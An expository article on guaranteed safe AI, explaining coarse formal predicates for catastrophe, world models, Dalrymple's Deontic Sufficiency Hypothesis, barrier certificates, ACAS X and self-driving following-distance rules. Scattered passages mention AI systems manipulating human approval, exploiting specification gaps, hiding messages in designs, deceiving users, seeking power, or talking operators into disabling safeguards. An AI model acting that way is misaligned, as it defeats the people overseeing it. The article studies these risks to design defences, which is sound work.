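# Specifying catastrophe as a coarse formal predicate over a world model

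## World models, trajectories and predicates

Specifying catastrophe as a coarse formal predicate over a world model is a proposed method for making powerful AI systems safe. Its supporters want to prove, before an AI system acts, that it will not cause a catastrophe, or that the probability of one stays below a stated limit. Such a proof requires someone to define "catastrophe" exactly, as a formal condition that is true or false of what happens in a mathematical model of the world. The condition is deliberately simple because nobody can write down everything that people value.

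The method belongs to a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, introduced the name in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The paper's argument starts from the limits of testing, which can find examples of dangerous behaviour in a system but cannot show that there are none. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a research area but warns that the world models it needs are still hard to construct.

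### A waterworks with an AI controller

To illustrate the vocabulary with a small example, suppose a city lets an AI system control chlorine dosing at its waterworks. Utilities add chlorine to destroy or inactivate microbes (Washington State Department of Health, *Drinking Water Disinfection*), but too much chlorine is also hazardous. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a maximum of 4.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L) in its *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2009), and lists eye and nose irritation among the possible effects of long-term exposure above that level.

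The case is close to real research. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) developed neural networks to control chlorine injection in a simulated network of pipes. Their controller can inject chlorine at five stations, using chlorine readings from 17 points and flow readings from two pipes.

The **state** is everything the model tracks at one moment: the flow in each pipe, the pressure at each junction, and the chlorine concentration at each point. An **action** is what the AI system does at one step, which here is setting five doses, one per station. The system receives observations, here 19 readings, rather than the whole state, and some important things do not show up in them directly. For example, a surge of pathogens or organic matter sometimes enters the pipes in the simulation, and the system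 has no sensor for it.

A **policy** is a rule that gives the system's next action, or the probability of each action, from what it has observed and done so far. "Inject 0.3 mg/L at every station, always" is a policy, and so is a neural network with millions of parameters. A **trajectory** is the sequence of states and actions that results over time. Monsia and colleagues used five-minute steps and three-day runs, so each of their trajectories has 864 steps. A year-long trajectory with the same step length would have 105,120.

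A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the state changes in response to the system's actions. Waterworks already have one in EPANET, a free EPA simulator that computes the flow in each pipe, the pressure at each junction, the age of the water, and the concentration of a chemical as it moves and decays. According to EPA's *Use of Modeling to Protect Water Quality* (2023), utilities can use such models to work out how a change in operations would affect disinfectant levels. Real models usually have to use probabilities, since nobody knows how much water people will draw tomorrow.

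EPANET was too slow for the thousands of trial runs that Monsia and colleagues needed, so they trained a second neural network to imitate it. Both are world models in the sense that they predict what happens next. They differ greatly as a basis for proof, because an engineer can read and dispute EPANET's equations, but nobody can check the network's learned weights line by line. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (2026) calls for learned models that are "not only predictive but also formally analyzable".

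### Predicates on states and on trajectories

A **predicate** is a condition that is either true or false of a given state or trajectory. "Chlorine at the tap is above 4 mg/L" is a predicate on states, so it can be checked at a single moment. "Chlorine at the tap is above 4 mg/L at any time this year" is a predicate on trajectories, and it is true if the first predicate is true of at least one state in that year.

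Many trajectory predicates do not reduce to single states like this. The US legal test for chlorine, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), is a running annual average, computed every quarter, of the monthly averages of a utility's samples. A plant that averages 1 mg/L for eleven months and 12 mg/L in the twelfth has an annual average of about 1.9 mg/L and passes. Under "above 4 mg/L at any time", the same year fails by a wide margin. The eCFR, the online edition of the same code, also has a rule that disinfectant in water entering the pipes may not stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. No single state can break that rule, because at five-minute steps a violation takes about fifty low readings in a row.

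Several predicates fit the phrase "too much chlorine", and they give different results for particular years. The phrase therefore doesn't specify a predicate until somebody chooses one of them.

### Why a limit on outputs is not enough

The chlorine dose alone does not determine the concentration in the water people drink at the tap. The incoming water already carries some chlorine, between 0.4 and 0.6 mg/L in the simulation. Organic matter uses some up, and more decays while the water sits in the pipes. Demand usually falls at night, and the same mass of chlorine ends up more concentrated in that lower flow than in the morning peak. A cap on the dose is still worth having, and it is simpler because an engineer could check it from the controller's outputs without a model of the pipes.

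Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish input-output relations from input-outcome relations. Without a world model, a verifier can check only which outputs follow from which inputs. Checking outcomes also requires a description of what the outputs do in the world. The gap between output and outcome is modest for a chlorine pump and very wide for a chatbot, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the person who follows it.

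The model also limits what a predicate can be about. A model that tracks only water and chlorine cannot express the condition "no resident catches a waterborne disease", because it includes neither microbes nor residents. EPA offers an extension to EPANET that simulates reactions among several chemical and biological agents, which would add microbes but not residents. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for a model detailed enough to express the specification and cover every effect that bears on it, not for a complete model of the world.

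### Predicates and rewards

Much AI safety research describes good behaviour with a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens, and training pushes the system towards the highest total it can reach. Because a reward ranks all outcomes, some other trajectory might score slightly higher however well the waterworks runs. A predicate only divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that don't. A year in which chlorine peaks at 3.9 mg/L and a year in which it peaks at 1 mg/L satisfy "never above 4" equally, so a policy that already meets the condition has nothing more to gain from it.

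Dalrymple and colleagues require that a safety specification be possible to satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". The worry is that a system which keeps increasing a number will eventually reach strange situations in which a higher number no longer matches what was intended. Their specifications may include a reward function as long as it has an upper bound, and may also include conditions that reward functions typically cannot express, such as statements about what would have happened if the system had acted differently.

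The chlorine experiments show what can go wrong with a single score. Monsia and colleagues scored controllers on how far chlorine strayed from a target band of 0.2 to 0.4 mg/L, how uneven it was across the network, how abruptly the doses changed and how much chlorine they used in total. The team measured infection risk only after training, because contamination struck at random and they could not calculate the risk step by step. Two controllers, trained by different methods on the sum of the four scores, both ended up injecting almost no chlorine. Their infection-risk score was 5.16, compared with 3.63 for the best compromise among controllers for which the team kept the four objectives separate. The team had already weighted a shortfall of chlorine five times as heavily as an excess, because controllers kept settling on almost no chlorine.

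The team's explanation is that the combined reward was probably too noisy, and the comparison rests on one held-out three-day scenario. A predicate would not have been enough by itself. If the people writing it had also left infection out, a policy could have satisfied it and still let people fall ill. But a predicate does prevent some trade-offs. In a summed reward, a saving on chlorine can offset a breach of the lower limit, whereas the predicate "never below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours" rules out any longer breach regardless of the saving.

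A predicate of this kind determines only which policies are allowed. The city also wants water that is cheap and tastes decent, so it needs a separate objective to choose a good policy for the controller from among them.

### Safety properties and liveness properties

The word "safety" has an older meaning in program verification. Informally, a safety property means that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property means that some good thing eventually does. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) use an exact version, in which a run of a program is an infinite sequence of states and a property is a set of such sequences. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever.

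- P is a **safety property** if every sequence that violates P has some finite opening stretch after which no continuation could satisfy P.
- P is a **liveness property** if every finite stretch, whatever happened in it, has at least one continuation that satisfies P.

"Chlorine never exceeds 4 mg/L" is a safety property because any violation happens at a particular moment and nothing that happens later can undo it. "After every pump failure, chlorine eventually returns to the water" is a liveness property. Even a ten-year outage does not violate it, because the chlorine might still return the next day. Adding a four-hour deadline turns it into a safety property, because the property is then violated as soon as four hours pass without chlorine returning.

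Many requirements mix safety and liveness. "Chlorine stays below 4 mg/L until a crew repairs the broken main, and a crew does repair it" has a safety part before the comma and a liveness part after it. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property recognisable by a certain kind of finite-state machine can be split this way. The split is useful because the two parts call for different proofs. To prove safety, one shows that the condition holds at the start and that no step can break it. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink for ever, such as the number of repairs ahead in the queue.

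A predicate that covers a fixed period, such as one year, is always a safety property in this sense, because the trajectory up to the end of that period determines whether the predicate holds. The distinction matters only when a guarantee has no end date.

In their work on guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "safety" as a name for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, rather than in the strict sense of formal methods. Their examples include translating a program into another language without changing what it does, and diagnosing a disease precisely. By that usage, a city could include "every home has running water" in the safety specification of its waterworks.

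### World model, specification and verifier

With these terms the scheme itself is short. Dalrymple and colleagues combine a world model, a **safety specification**, which states formally which effects are acceptable, and a **verifier**, which proves or bounds how far a policy meets the specification within the world model. In their notation a specification ψ takes a policy π and a world model m and returns a number between 0 and 1. For the waterworks it could be

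ψ(π, m) = the probability, in model m under policy π, that chlorine at every tap stays at or below 4 mg/L all year.

The verifier computes this number or a bound on it, and the system qualifies if the result falls in an agreed range, such as 0.999999 or higher. The guarantee can therefore be stronger or weaker, even though the predicate is either true or false of each trajectory. If nobody can justify a single probability distribution, the model may include a set of them, and the bound must hold for every one.

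The scheme works regardless of how the policy was built or whether anyone understands its inner workings, so long as the verifier can establish the bound. The authors also see a political benefit, since residents who don't understand neural networks can still argue about whether the limit should be 4 mg/L. Ideally, the authors would have society set such criteria by collective deliberation. The drawback is that every guarantee is relative to the model. If the city's engineers left a pipe out of it, the proof does not cover the taps on that pipe.

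### Coarse and conservative

The terms "coarse" and "conservative" are easy to confuse. A predicate is **coarse** if it draws few distinctions between outcomes, and so leaves out most of what people value. It is **conservative** if everything it permits is safe, but it also forbids some safe things. Dalrymple and colleagues describe conservative predicates as sufficient but not necessary for safety, and give the example of requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world.

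"The plant does not explode" is coarse but not conservative, because a controller could satisfy it while poisoning the whole city. "No chlorine is ever added" is also coarse, but it forbids too much, including the ordinary dosing the controller is there to do. A rulebook with a separate limit for every junction, hour and season, each set at half the harmful level, would be conservative but not coarse. Making a definition coarse therefore does not make it conservative. The case for coarse definitions of catastrophe depends on finding ones that are also conservative and still let the system do something useful.

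The rule "No chlorine is ever added" does protect people from too much chlorine if the incoming water is as weakly chlorinated as in the simulation. But it also makes an outbreak more likely, because it forbids adding the chlorine that would kill microbes. A predicate that is conservative about one harm can increase the risk of another, so anyone who offers a conservative definition has to name the harms it covers.

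## The argument that ruling out catastrophe is enough

In December 2022 the computer scientist David Dalrymple conjectured that a definition of catastrophe can be coarse and conservative and still let a system do something useful. He called this the **Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis**. Deontic logic is the logic of permission and obligation, and the idea is that a few well-chosen prohibitions are sufficient for humanity to survive powerful AI.

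The conjecture is part of a larger plan, the Open Agency Architecture. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple ("davidad") proofread, explains the plan. AI systems close to human-level ability would help scientists write a formal world model, and people would write a list of conditions in the model's language. Engineers would then train a policy inside the model and prove that it meets the conditions before anyone used it. The policy's purpose would be to end the period in which someone might deploy an AI system that kills everyone, without creating a worse danger. For that purpose, Dalrymple needs conditions that keep people alive and safe, not a formal description of a good future.

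### What the hypothesis claims

Dalrymple states the hypothesis in terms of features. A **feature** assigns each trajectory a number that is zero or negative. Zero means that the trajectory fully meets some condition, and a negative number measures how far it falls short. For the waterworks, a feature for too much chlorine could be

f₁(τ) = min(0, 4 − the highest chlorine level at any tap in trajectory τ).

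Any year that peaks at or below 4 mg/L gets zero. A peak of 4.1 gives −0.1 and a peak of 12 gives −8. A second feature, f₂, could be minus the number of hours that the longest spell of weakly chlorinated water runs past the permitted four, so a six-hour spell gives −2.

The hypothesis is that there is a set of features f₁, …, fₙ of finite trajectories for which all of the following hold:

- People can understand the features.
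- People can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable if every feature is near zero.
- It is feasible, with high probability and with technology within the reach of science, to bring every feature to zero.

Given a small chosen tolerance ε, the predicate Q is true of a trajectory τ if fᵢ(τ) ≥ −ε for every feature fᵢ. No feature can rise above zero, so even their sum is near zero only when every feature is. This prevents the trade-offs that the summed reward allowed in the chlorine experiments.

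The features apply to whole trajectories, including the system's actions, because a condition on the final state alone would allow any means of reaching it. Dalrymple would also stop rewarding certainty beyond some level, such as a 98% chance of success. A system can nearly always make an outcome slightly more probable by gaining more power, so rewarding the highest possible probability would encourage it to seek power.

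The plan's trajectories are finite and short. Kolly and Segerie give a week as an example for the high-level policy and a minute for the narrow systems that carry out its subtasks, after which each is supposed to shut down. But existential safety depends on what happens long after that week. A verifier can prove that the features stay near zero during the week, but not that humanity is therefore safe, unless somebody also formalises existential safety, which the features are meant to make unnecessary. People have to make that last inference, and Dalrymple asks only for reasonable confidence in it.

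How hard the inference is depends on what "existential safety" has to exclude. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation that some people survive, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term future. They point out that avoiding one of these does not establish that the others have been avoided, and that disempowerment need not begin with a disaster. It could come about as people gradually hand over more decisions, without any obviously terrible event, so features that detect mass death would miss it.

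*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* includes the blunter objection that no finite set of rules could ensure existential safety. One example is an AI system that automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive.

### A property between two extremes

Dalrymple's reason for optimism is that there is a great deal of room between a complete account of human values and the bare minimum. He expresses this as a chain of implications, in which Q is some property of trajectories:

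everything people would endorse on reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

The left-hand end is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. An arrow from A to B means every trajectory that satisfies A also satisfies B. Q is therefore weaker than the whole of human values and stronger than a ban on killing everyone. Dalrymple finds it plausible that some natural property lies strictly between the two, and his main candidate is respect for the boundaries around people and other living things.

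The right-hand arrow makes Q protective, but only against the outcome at the end of the chain. A trajectory in which half of humanity dies satisfies "don't kill everyone", so Q has to exclude much more than the chain requires to deliver existential safety. The left-hand arrow limits what Q can forbid, because it requires Q to permit any trajectory that honours every principle people would endorse on reflection. "No AI system ever acts" fails this test, assuming that at least one fully good future includes some help from AI.

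Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's example that someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that their ears are safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. A sound meter is enough to check whether a concert is safe for the audience's hearing, whereas judging whether it is good would require taste, knowledge of the genre and perhaps a theory of harmony.

The example shows that a coarse condition can protect something valuable without describing it, but can also forbid things people want. Plenty of good rock concerts are louder than 80 decibels, so the left-hand arrow fails for this Q, as it often will for a conservative condition. The hypothesis doesn't depend on the left-hand arrow, because it requires only that people can feasibly meet the condition.

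The comparison has another weakness. Concerts damage hearing through sound level, a physical quantity that people understand and can measure, so a limit on it prevents the damage. A powerful AI system could endanger humanity by many routes, including some that nobody has thought of. For the analogy to hold, all of those routes would have to pass through a small set of quantities.

### The argument as five premises

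Written out as premises, the case for specifying catastrophe in place of values is:

1. Nobody can formalise the whole of human values in time.
2. Some condition Q rules out catastrophe.
3. Q leaves useful tasks possible.
4. The terms in Q refer to the right things in the world.
5. A verifier can check policies against Q.

If premises 2 to 5 hold for the same Q, people can use a powerful system for some purposes without first working out everything they value. The premise about formalising human values gives the reason for aiming only to rule out catastrophe. The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis covers the claims that Q rules out catastrophe and that it still allows the system to do something useful. Kolly and Segerie list separate hypotheses for other parts of the plan, including that scientists can build a sufficiently accurate world model and that a verifier can prove bounds within it. A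 sceptical reader who commented on their explanation listed those two hypotheses and the plan's political feasibility as core disagreements, but not the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis.

Premises 2 and 3 are each trivial on their own, which is easiest to see with sets. Let C be the set of trajectories in which an AI system causes a catastrophe, and let U be the set in which it completes some useful task. Let Q also stand for the set of trajectories that Q permits.

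| Choice of Q | Rules out catastrophe (Q ∩ C is empty) | Leaves useful tasks possible (Q ∩ U is not empty) |
|---|---|---|
| "No AI system ever acts" | Yes | No |
| "Anything is permitted" | No | Yes |
| The Q that the argument needs | Yes | Yes |

Premise 2 is trivially true if Q is "No AI system ever acts", since that rules out every catastrophe an AI system could cause, and premise 3 is trivially true if Q is "Anything is permitted". The claim is substantive only if a single Q makes both premises true.

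Even then, the set of all trajectories outside C would trivially meet both requirements for Q, as long as some useful trajectory is not catastrophic. But to write this set down, somebody would have to define catastrophe exactly, which was the original problem. The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on Dalrymple's requirement that people can understand the features. He has to find a Q that people can state and judge for themselves, and that does not simply repeat the word "catastrophe".

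A system chooses a policy and cannot choose a trajectory directly, so Q can contain useful trajectories that no policy can reliably produce. The condition "chlorine at every tap is exactly 0.3 mg/L all year" permits a useful year, but no controller could meet it while demand rises and falls and contamination arrives without warning. Useful tasks are possible in practice only if some useful policy has a probability of leaving Q that is below the agreed limit.

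### Whether anyone still needs to formalise values

The premise that nobody can formalise human values in time looks as secure as it did in 2022, but Dalrymple no longer draws the same conclusion from it. In a written *Dialogue* with Gabriel Alfour (2026), he argued that somewhere between the abilities of GPT-4 and those of Opus 4.5, leading language models came to grasp what it means to be good, in the course of learning almost every other human concept. Alfour objected that neither people nor language models have discovered any such general notion of goodness, and that models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on how one asks. Dalrymple accepted that models often try to deceive their users and do not reliably act on what he thinks they have grasped.

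In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (2026), Vals and davidad discuss how people should tell a model what they want it to be like. Davidad recommends natural language, which people and models already use, over reward specifications that engineers write by hand.

If he is right, people may be able to give a system good values without formalising them, which would weaken the main motive for a coarse Q. His evidence is hard for anyone else to assess because it comes from his own long conversations with models. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he described it as too empirical to pass on. Even if a model does have good values, they do not supply a proof about its behaviour, and a verifier still needs a formal condition to check.

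### How complete a specification has to be

In their work on guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of safety specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The waterworks examples here are only illustrations.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example for the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The controller runs without any stated limit |
| 1 | Human judges go by their intuitions and preferences | A panel of residents says whether it is happy |
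| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI system interprets | "Keep the water safe" |
| 3 | Hand-written conditions for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Chlorine at every tap stays at or below 4 mg/L |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks linking some human concepts to physical states | "No resident falls ill", where a trained network decides who is ill |
| 5 | Many parts that AI systems write and people audit | A long safety code that AI drafts and engineers check |
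| 6 | Hand-written conditions for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise | No resident comes to harm by any route |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Everything residents might want, from their water and from life |

A Q that secures existential safety is well short of Level 7, since it leaves out most of what people value. If people wrote it by hand, it would be at Level 6, because it would have to cover every route to an existential catastrophe. The Open Agency Architecture also uses language models to help draft Q, which moves Q towards Level 5. If the definition relied on a neural network to recognise, say, a living person, it would be at Level 4. The 80-decibel rule is at Level 3, and much of its appeal is that it is easy to write. The hypothesis is more ambitious than this example, because it requires a specification that is as simple as one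 at Level 3 but covers as much as one at Level 6.

An incomplete specification can still be safe if people survive the consequences of its omissions and can notice and correct them. If the specification for the waterworks omits taste, the controller might produce unpleasant water for a year, but residents would complain and the city would change the specification. Omitting infection is more dangerous, because people could die before anyone corrected the mistake.

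Dalrymple relies on this kind of correction. In his plan, a timer periodically shuts the system down. People can then change course, provided the specification has kept most of them physically and mentally intact. He would limit the system to preventing catastrophe and perhaps a handful of bounded jobs, such as supplying clean water. This would give people more time and make experiments less risky while they work on the harder problem of what they want in the long run.

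The argument therefore fails if Q permits a catastrophic trajectory, whereas wrongly forbidding a harmless one only deprives people of something useful. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may need to be very accurate, because a capable system can exploit any gap between measured and actual harm. Using a predicate only partly reduces this need for accuracy, since the system is also pursuing a task, and the best way to do that task may be barely within what Q permits.

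### Why the condition should be formal

One objection is that the formal condition is unnecessary. People decide informally whether an outcome is a catastrophe. They can make mistakes when translating that judgement into mathematics, and even a correct translation is only as good as the judgement itself. It would seem simpler to show people what the system is likely to do and ask them whether it is acceptable.

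Dalrymple replies that formal conditions are like laws, which provide bright lines. A speed limit is a poor definition of dangerous driving, since some people drive safely above it and others dangerously below it. But the driver and the police officer can both know in advance what counts as a violation, without having to settle what makes driving dangerous. A rule that everyone can apply in the same way may be worth having even if a wise observer would judge the danger more accurately.

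The comparison has limits, because courts interpret laws when an unusual case comes up, whereas a verifier applies a predicate exactly as written. But there are two other reasons to want a formal condition, and they matter more as systems become more capable. First, informal judgement, like testing, covers only the outcomes that someone looks at. Second, a system can manipulate informal judgement. If it learns from human approval of its plans, it can do well by making them look good. In Dalrymple's scheme, the system may argue only that a policy satisfies the specification in the world model, and a verifier can check that argument mechanically. People debate what is acceptable while they draft the specification, with help only from AI systems that are not smarter than they are.

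Informal judgement still has a role in this arrangement. Kolly and Segerie describe language models that search for extreme situations in which all the conditions hold yet people are unhappy. Each such case points to a missing condition. The objection is right that people can make errors when they translate their judgement into a formal condition, and the scheme concentrates the risk there. Ammann similarly writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that, with large-scale proof search by AI, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Ammann directs a British government research programme that Dalrymple previously ran, and wants part of its work to help people audit those specs and assumptions. A short, coarse condition is easier to audit than a long one, provided that its terms are clear.

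### How far Dalrymple takes the claim

Dalrymple has never presented the hypothesis as a permanent solution. Kolly and Segerie report that he was optimistic about finding conditions that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until people found something better. They add that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky, since the policy would greatly influence the world throughout that time. A guarantee that lasts for weeks is useful if people can renew it or use the time to develop a better one, but it is much less useful against a danger that can outlast it.

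He also accepts that the absence of catastrophe is still hard to specify and will take a lot of work. He thinks most of the difficulty lies in connecting high-level human concepts to the physical mechanisms through which an AI system can act. "No one is killed" contains very little moral theory, but to use it in a proof, someone has to define a person and a death in terms of the quantities that the world model tracks. The hypothesis therefore replaces much of the ethical problem with a scientific one, in the hope that the scientific one is easier. This is harder to do for some catastrophes. If AI-generated propaganda left most people unable to think clearly, for example, it would be hard to define what had gone wrong without saying something about how people ought to form their beliefs.

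In 2023 Dalrymple estimated a chance of about 30% that the whole plan would work in time. One of the two people who wrote the 2023 explanation later reviewed the plan's progress and was most worried by the lack of any prototypes, even in something as simple as a video game. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, the British agency that funds the programme, reports that general AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected. He therefore dropped plans to fund specialised models and broadened the programme's mathematical tools. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. By May 2026, Ammann had also concluded that governments were less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper.

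In the 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said that in his work from 2022 to 2025 he had assumed international coordination would make everyone with enough computing power use AI safely. He no longer thinks this is feasible, partly because of a reported Chinese project to end dependence on foreign chip-making technology. He still thinks the approach is technically possible in narrow applications, where people can reliably audit the specification of what counts as a safety hazard.

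His example is a protective mask with a required cost, weight and efficiency. The specification would add perhaps fifty tie-breaking criteria, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design satisfied it. A superintelligent system that produced the design could not hide a message or a harmful feature in it, because it would have no choices left to make. Dalrymple estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly generate about 5 to 12% of GDP. These specifications are safe for nearly the opposite reason to a coarse Q, which leaves a system free to choose among many policies.

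## Unsafe states in aircraft, cars, plants and robots

Engineers of **cyber-physical systems**, in which software controls physical equipment, have defined disaster coarsely for decades. They specify a set of unsafe states and look for a rule that keeps the machine out of them, without listing everything that makes a flight or a drive go well. Their record is the best available evidence on whether a simple condition can rule out a disaster and still leave the machine useful.

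### Keeping chlorine below a limit forever

Suppose that one tank at the waterworks follows a simple model. The chlorine level is x, in mg/L, and a tenth of it decays in each time step. The controller adds a dose u, and a disturbance w that nobody controls adds or removes at most 0.05:

next x = 0.9x + u + w

Any level above 4 is unsafe. The engineer permits only doses that satisfy

u ≤ 3.45 − 0.9x.

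Under this rule the next level is at most 0.9x + (3.45 − 0.9x) + 0.05, which is 3.5. A tank that starts at or below 3.5 therefore stays at or below 3.5 at every later step. The levels up to 3.5 form an **invariant set**, which is a set the system never leaves once it is inside. The rule also always permits some dose, because even at 3.5 it allows up to 0.30.

The proof does not depend on the controller. A few lines of code between the controller and the pump can cut any excessive dose to the limit, whether an engineer or a neural network proposed it. At 3 mg/L, for example, the limit is 0.75. Without this code, a controller that output doses of 1.0 twice in a row could push the tank to 3.75 mg/L and then to about 4.4 mg/L.

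A **barrier certificate** expresses the same kind of proof as a function B of the state, with three properties:

- B is zero or negative wherever the system may start.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- No permitted step goes from a state where B is zero or negative to one where B is positive.

For the tank, B(x) = x − 3.5 is a barrier certificate. The control theorists Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced these certificates in 2004. Other versions bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state when disturbances are random. Checking the tank's certificate takes one line of algebra, but finding one for a network of hundreds of pipes may take a long computer search, which can fail even if the network is safe.

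The rule barely restricts the waterworks. At 1 mg/L it allows a dose of up to 2.55, far more than anyone would want to add. A fixed cap that ignored the current level would have to be 0.30 to give the same guarantee. The engineer can also add a lower limit, u ≥ 0.25 − 0.9x, which keeps the level from falling below 0.2 after any step and never conflicts with the upper limit.

But the guarantee depends on the numbers in the model. If the sensor can read 0.1 too low, the upper limit has to drop to 3.36 minus 0.9 times the reading. A single surge of 0.6 could carry the tank past 4 despite the rule. The proof also assumes that the controller affects the water only through the dose. A system that could talk an operator into switching off the filter could raise x in a way the equation leaves out.

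### A flat cylinder around an aircraft

Collision-avoidance systems tell airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examines the system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the one on large passenger aircraft. The unsafe state is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

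This predicate is coarse because it ignores the ground, the weather and the passengers. It is conservative about collisions because two aircraft that pass 400 feet apart at the same height violate it even though they are unharmed.

ACAS X takes its advice from a very large table of scores, which an optimiser filled in beforehand by weighing the probability of a near collision against the nuisance of needless advice. The table wasn't designed with a proof in mind, so researchers checked it indirectly. For each piece of advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", they worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid the cylinder around the other aircraft. They proved these regions correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, and then compared them with the table at all 648,591,384,375 points of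 its grid. Each comparison needed only arithmetic, not a simulation of the encounter.

For a pilot who reacts after three seconds, the table's advice fell outside the safe region at about 15 billion points (2.3%) where safer advice was available. The other 97.7% includes unsafe encounters in which no advice met the safety condition.

One counterexample shows how the optimised table could make an encounter more dangerous. An aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet above it and 4,000 feet away, descends at the same rate. If both carry on, the first passes hundreds of feet above the second. The table's advice is "do not climb", so the first aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two have a near mid-air collision. The developers traced much of the problem to poor estimates of horizontal timing and began improving them.

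The proof assumes that both aircraft's positions are known perfectly, that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot follows the advice forever. Jeannin and colleagues point out that many of their counterexamples may be false alarms, because the real system would often correct its advice a few seconds later. In 2021, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* relaxed one of these assumptions by modelling another aircraft that can make its own decisions, including confused ones that interfere with the escape.

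One remedy Jeannin's team discussed with the developers was to check each piece of advice against the safe regions in flight and replace it if it failed. This works like the chlorine filter, but it checks the output of an optimised table instead of a dosing controller. Unlike the tank, an aircraft can start outside every safe region. For example, no filter can help two aircraft that are already flying head-on and are too close to avoid each other.

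### One in a billion per flight hour

American and European certification guidance uses an even coarser category for failures of an airliner's own equipment. A **catastrophic failure condition** would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The manufacturer has to show that no single failure can cause such a condition and that its average probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

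According to the European guidance, the number was derived from past accident rates. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had occurred about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited the probability of a serious accident from system failures to one in ten million per flight hour. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the limit equally among them. The resulting figure of one in a billion per flight hour applies to a single failure condition and is not the probability of a crash.

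No manufacturer can directly test for a failure rate of one per billion flight hours, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers combine the known failure rates of components, which is valid only if they have accounted for failures with a shared cause. They do not calculate a failure rate for software mistakes, so the one-in-a-billion figure does not cover the kind of error that matters most in an AI system. Where software could contribute to a catastrophe, the guidance calls for a more rigorous development process instead.

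The category also depends on analysts classifying each failure correctly. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS, a piece of flight-control software on the 737 MAX, as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would react quickly. The one-in-a-billion requirement therefore did not apply to that failure. Two crashes involving MCAS, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

### A following distance for cars

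Nobody can guarantee that a car on a busy road will never be in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, give the example in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* of a car surrounded by others, which cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. They write that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot". Their model, **Responsibility-Sensitive Safety** (RSS), therefore uses a weaker predicate, under which a car must never cause a crash, given reasonable assumptions about how others drive.

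They wanted a proof because road testing would take too long. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours, and the team wanted a rate a thousand times lower. They estimated that demonstrating this statistically would take 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

RSS formalises five common-sense rules, including not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. The simplest is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case that the rule considers, the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating, and the rear car brakes only after a response time. The minimum safe distance is

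d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2c,

or zero if this comes out negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most c. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

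For two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one, the formula gives 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 metres. A driver who keeps the familiar two-second gap would be 60 metres behind.

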